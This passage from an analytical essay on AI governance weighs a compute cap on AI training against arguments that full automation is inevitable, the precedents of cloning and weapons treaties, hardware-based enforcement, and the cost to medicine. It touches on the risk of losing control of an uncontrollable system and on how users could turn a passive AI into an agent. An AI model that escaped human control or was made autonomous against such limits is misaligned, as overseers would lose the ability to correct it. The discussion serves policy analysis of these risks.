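Users also have to keep the system passive. Someone could ask it which step would be most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that step, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate this, and the program and the system together would be an agent. Bengio's design makes an agent less likely to appear by accident, but it can't stop people from building one on purpose, so it would still need laws about who may run the system and how.

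### The claim that tools will lose anyway

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, think proposals like these are futile. *The future of AI is already written* calls the choice between tools that assist people and agents that replace them a false one, and compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way.

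Part of their case is that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, so if one inventor holds back, another will soon take their place. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design.

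That is a good reason to doubt that a single company could prevent AGI by declining to build it, but a weaker reason to doubt that a limit binding every company would work, because some inventions are much easier to make unnoticed than others. Hall worked in a woodshed, whereas training one of the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses.

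The rest of their case is that competition favors full automation. A thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once, while a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in. If software instantly does 95% of the work on an insurance claim and a person must do the rest, each employee can handle at most 20 times as many claims as before. A rival that needs no employees does not have this limit. Barnett and colleagues conclude that firms and countries that insist on keeping people involved will fall behind. In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen described another advantage of systems that can act, which also counts against Scientist AI: they can choose what to look up and test, so they may learn faster than a system that waits for questions.

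This argument is persuasive about insurers but less so about institutions with no competitors. A defendant can't take her case to a cheaper court, and a tax office that keeps its human inspectors won't lose its taxpayers to a rival. Governments compete through their armies and economies, so they would face some of the same pressure. But a country could automate its factories and still keep its human judges, who would cost a tiny share of its income.

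### Drago's and Kulveit's replies

Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, calls the Mechanize position a faith. He points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport, even though people could have pushed carts. He also thinks Barnett and colleagues have made their claim impossible to test, because they can say that any technology people gave up must not have offered a decisive advantage.

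The Aztecs' failure to use the wheel for transport shows that a society can leave a useful technology unused for centuries. But they had no neighbours with carts, so the example is weak evidence of what happens under competition. The complaint about testing is fairer. Barnett and colleagues do say in advance which technologies nobody can stop, namely those that offer quick, overwhelming advantages and have no good substitute. But very few past technologies clearly fit that description, so there are few historical cases to test the claim against.

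Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power long before they could compete with coal, and large-scale production then made them cheap. He wants investors to do the same for AI that assists people, including "AlphaFold for everything", and thinks workers threatened by automation will pay for tools that keep them competitive. He would start now, while most people still have wages to spend. Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Mechanize sells automation and used its essay to recruit engineers, and Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is building AI that serves individual users.

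Renewable energy shows that public money can change which technology wins a market. Drago says renewables supply close to half of the world's electricity, but the research group Ember put the figure at about a third for 2024, when the world also burned a record amount of coal. A similar result for AI, with excellent tools sold alongside a growing number of autonomous systems, might satisfy Drago but not Aguirre, whose proposal requires that nobody build superintelligence.

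Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, objected that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's ability to act together as fixed. He thinks it has been growing and that AI could speed its growth by helping people negotiate and forecast better. He also noted that Barnett had suggested in 2023 using AI to foresee a loss of human control and find ways to prevent it. Another participant in the online exchange replied that a civilisation able to steer its technology might take 100 to 500 years to develop, while AI is a problem for the next 10 to 50. Kulveit's point is a good answer to the claim that the outcome is already fixed, but it gives much less reason to expect an agreement soon.

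### Cloning and nuclear arms

Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the hardest example to dismiss. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody is known to have done it. They respond that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. They also think that the time since it became feasible, about one generation, is too short to show much.

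Someone in the exchange with Kulveit disagreed, arguing that cloning could in effect produce millions of great mathematicians, which would probably be an immense advantage. That may be true, but the advantage would come only after the clones grew up, several elections later. Ordinary reproduction is also an easy substitute for cloning. Cloning is therefore decent evidence that countries can refuse a technology most people find repugnant, but it doesn't offer much support for the idea that they can refuse one that would pay for itself within a year.

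The same participant argued more convincingly that if the world could put off superintelligence for one generation, as it has put off cloning, researchers would have 25 more years to learn how to control it. Barnett and colleagues themselves say that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible. A temporary delay would be consistent with Aguirre's proposal, which would let people open the gates later if they learned to do so safely.

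Both sides cite nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues note that many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread, because nothing else was as powerful. Critics replied that the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and that no country has used one in war since 1945. Nine countries have them, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s.

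The countries that cut their nuclear arsenals kept enough warheads to destroy one another. A cap on AI would require a larger concession, because the leading powers would have to give up a capability before any of them had it. Nuclear weapons also serve their main purpose, deterrence, without being used, while a company earns money from an AI system only by running it.

The ban on biological weapons is a closer but discouraging precedent. More than 100 countries have agreed never to have such weapons, but the 1972 treaty has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme. Countries would likewise have little reason to trust a rival's promise to stay below a computing limit unless they could check it.

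### Whether the boundary can be measured

Regulators can count computation fairly well, which is why Aguirre chose it. He admits that it is a stand-in for ability, which is itself a stand-in for risk. It is also a proxy that gets worse every year. He cites a study which found that reaching a given performance at recognising images took 2.5 times less computation each year, and that the cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year. If both trends held for the most capable models, the cost of building a given system would be multiplied each year by

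0.7 / 2.5 = 0.28.

A model that cost $500 million to train would cost less than $1 million to train five years later. To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap from 10^27 to about 10^25 FLOP, the level at which Aguirre now proposes only a reporting requirement for companies. He acknowledges that the cap might not be useful for long.

The cap would also be a tight limit already. When Aguirre proposed it in March 2025, no existing model had reached it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the limit. At the recent growth rate of four or five times a year, developers would have reached the cap in the first half of 2026. Most of them no longer publish their compute figures, so outsiders can't tell which models the rule would now ban. Aguirre warns that governments find it extremely hard to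 withdraw a system once people are using it.

The three properties are harder to measure than computation, partly because they grow together. Aguirre notes that a system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about half the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it can complete a task of nearly 700 steps half the time. A developer trying only to make a tool more accurate would therefore also make it much more autonomous. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Several companies already sell general models that write software for hours with little supervision.

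Narrow systems can be dangerous too. A program that only answers expert questions about viruses is strong in just one property, but Aguirre thinks it should probably face stricter rules than its tier requires. This matters for medicine because the knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous.

### Whether competitors would keep to it

Aguirre hopes to enforce the limits mainly through the hardware, which few companies can make. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Manufacturers could build in a secret key that lets a chip run large jobs only while it keeps receiving permission. The key could also help show where the chip is. If a chip answers a signed message within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometres from the sender, because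 light can't travel further than that and back in that time.

He proposes that the United States first stop training runs above the cap, then license large clusters of chips, and then negotiate a treaty with China and the other chip-making countries. A new agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would receive reports directly from the hardware. He also supports *A Narrow Path*, a rival plan to put all of the most advanced development under one international body, but thinks it would need even more political will than his own.

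American export controls offer a partial test. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If that bought 25,000 chips at $40,000 each, and each managed 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would take about 15 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. Smuggling on that scale would be a slow way to break the cap. But if training methods became 2.5 times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about six months. China is also trying hard to make its own advanced chips.

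A treaty would work only while the largest powers wanted it to. Aguirre says that at least the United States and China must each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and he admits that the record of preventing major powers from developing something they badly want "isn't great". He thinks they have such reasons, because a system nobody can control would be useless to the country that built it first. This argument will not persuade a government that believes it could control one. The hardware could still help two wary governments trust each other, which the treaty on biological weapons did not do.

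### How much medicine would lose

Aguirre thinks tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI, including in medicine. AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so narrow scientific systems could grow enormously before reaching the cap. He would give biologists and doctors powerful tools instead of replacing them with "a million digital geniuses". He grants that curing every disease would take longer this way, which he calls "a real cost".

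How much longer cures would take without autonomous AI depends on what slows their development. Suppose a new treatment takes 12 years, with three years of thinking and nine of laboratory work, trials and approval. AI tools that halved the thinking would cut the total to ten and a half years. Autonomous systems that cut the thinking to almost nothing would bring it down to about nine, so using only tools would delay the treatment by about a year and a half. If autonomous systems could also run laboratories and plan trials well enough to cut the other nine years to five, the delay would be about five and a half years. Javorsky's account of the obstacles points to the shorter delay, and Amodei's virtual biologist to the longer one.

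The break-even calculation for slowing AI down can be applied to these delays. If every cancer cure arrived a year and a half late, the cap would have to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 0.18 percentage points to save as many lives as the delay would lose. If the cures arrived five and a half years late, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.7 points. If AI would otherwise have abolished death from every cause, the same five-and-a-half-year delay would require a reduction of nearly 4 points.

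General systems have already done some useful medical research. In early 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, built on its Gemini language model, suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and some inhibited cancer cells in laboratory tests. A few months later, the non-profit FutureHouse reported that its system Robin had identified an eye drug, ripasudil, as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin's language models proposed the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose the disease and did the laboratory work. Neither result shows that a drug helps patients, but both depended on reading widely and connecting ideas. A narrow system like AlphaFold can't do that, so "AlphaFold for everything" would probably not be enough.

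These results weaken Aguirre's version less, because it allows general systems at about human level and both results came from models well below his cap. The cap would hold medicine back significantly only if systems above it were much better at medicine than systems below it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. General models improved greatly that year, most clearly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Answers in biology can't be checked as quickly, and Amodei conceded that year that the industry had not yet delivered on its big promises. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 also suggest that limiting a model by subject can hold medicine back more than modestly limiting its power.

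Aguirre responds to the remaining loss by arguing that people can wait until AGI is safe, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". If AI could abolish death, a ten-year wait would exclude the 550 million people who died in the meantime. Most of them would be old or already ill, the people for whom politicians and executives promise the cures.

Countries could reduce that loss by agreeing to lift the cap for a single medical project in a closed facility. But a model that could run a cancer laboratory could probably do many other jobs, and Aguirre warns that once a costly system exists, its owners will want to use it and others will try to steal it. An exemption for medicine would be safe only if governments could restrict a general system to one permitted use, and a government that could do that reliably would need the cap much less.
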